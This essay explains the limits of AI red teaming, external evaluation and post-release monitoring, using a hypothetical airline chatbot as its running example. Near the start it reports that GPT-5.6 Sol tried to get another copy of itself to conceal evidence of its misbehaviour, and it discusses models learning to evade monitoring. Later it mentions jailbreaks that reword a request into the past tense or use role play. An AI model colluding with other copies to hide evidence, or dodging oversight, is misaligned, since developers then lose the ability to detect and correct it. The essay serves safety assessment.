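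OpenAI reported incidents of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

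A good result could still persuade METR, because it also considers how a developer trains its models. It praises OpenAI for not training models to make their written reasoning look better, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. Fewer incidents would be more convincing if the developer could show that it had avoided such training. METR says that outsiders can't use ordinary pre-release tests to check whether a model is evading a developer's monitoring, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

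### Results may not carry over to new settings

The same international assessment found that models perform worse in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. This finding is about ability, but a model that misunderstands a request may also fail to refuse when it should. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is still limited to English.

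Even within one language, small changes to a prompt can get past safeguards. Kaur cites published attacks that work by putting a request in the past tense or giving the model a role to play. A model that refuses the original request may have learned to recognise its wording rather than the harm.

If the airline tests its chatbot in English and Spanish and then opens a route to Poland, it shouldn't assume that the results apply to Polish passengers. It should also test again if travel agencies start sending their own AI agents to negotiate refunds. Ziosi and colleagues write that researchers don't yet know how to infer real effects from tests of a model in some settings, including those where several agents interact.

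### Does red teaming replace wider assurance?

Critics mainly complain that companies and governments treat red teaming as proof of safety. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises and found that their goals were often vague. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder problems may have gone untested. Specific harmful examples were published from only three of the six. The paper accepts that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but objects to offering it as an answer to every safety concern.

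*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a Data & Society policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, explains that red teaming suits questions where people can agree on what counts as a flaw. At the 2023 DEF CON event, organisers set 21 specific challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. More than a thousand submissions did this, and everyone could agree that it was a flaw. Agreement is much harder when the question is whether a system is fair. Because the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, the event also couldn't reveal problems that nobody had thought of, and some participants doubted that it was red teaming at all.

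Majumdar and colleagues have a broader objection. They think red teams should examine what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to real-world failure, including the incentives of the people who run the system. At the airline, a team that only attacks the chatbot might never ask why customer relations staff get a bonus for refusing refunds.

Defenders reply that they never meant people to rely so heavily on red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues call it one tool alongside benchmarks, other outside assessments and research on AI's effects. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current red teaming works, but defend it as a way to go beyond benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole products. The two sides aren't far apart. The OpenAI paper even thanks one co-author each from the Data & Society brief and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*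 for their advice.

The reply is fair to the testers, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how others use their results. If the airline writes "independently red-teamed" on its website, passengers will probably take that as a promise of safety, whatever the testers wrote in their report. Even the largest developers often omit figures readers need to judge a test. In nine of their public documents, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and attempts.

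### Reviewers usually can't stop a release

An outside reviewer who finds a serious flaw can usually only report it. The firms that tested Astra's safeguards had no vote on its release. METR tells readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

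Ziosi and colleagues found little consensus on how developers should act on external assessments. Friedler and colleagues want organisations to arrange the staff and money for repairs before testing begins. Otherwise, the report may reach a team that has already moved on to another product.

The airline can give its reviewers more influence through the contract. The contract could commit it to delay the launch if any tester obtains an unearned voucher worth more than 50 euros, and to let someone outside the product team decide when the fix is good enough. The airline could still break the agreement, but it would find it harder to explain away a bad result.

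### What companies can learn after release

A staged release exposes fewer people to flaws that testers missed. If the popular chatbot fails in 0.1% of uses, a first stage limited to 100,000 uses a day would produce about 100 failures a day instead of 10,000. If the developer checks every use on the first day and finds no failures, the rule of three lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.003%, or 300 failures a day after full release.

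A staged release works only if the developer can detect the failures and the early users resemble later ones. Jones and colleagues warn that a model can appear safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information after billions of requests. A staged release is also a poor way to look for catastrophic failures, because even one would be too many.

After the full release, the airline could continue monitoring by having staff read 200 randomly chosen conversations a week. They would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of conversations, but only an 18% chance if it affects 0.1%. Checking every large voucher would be a better way to catch rarer and more expensive failures.

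Monitoring can also reveal what outside testers had no chance to see. OpenAI found incidents while monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, then shared them with METR. According to Ziosi and colleagues, both NIST's guidance on generative AI and the EU's code of practice call for monitoring after release. But developers publish little about where companies use their models, and methods for collecting usage information are inconsistent and may raise privacy concerns.

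Incident reports add information about harm that has already happened, so the airline could learn from a fraud at the insurer before suffering one itself. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect such cases, but participation is voluntary and the systems don't work together well. A lack of reports is also weak evidence of safety, because people have to notice a failure before they can report it. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a passenger 250 euros, she may never find out that the airline owed her the money.
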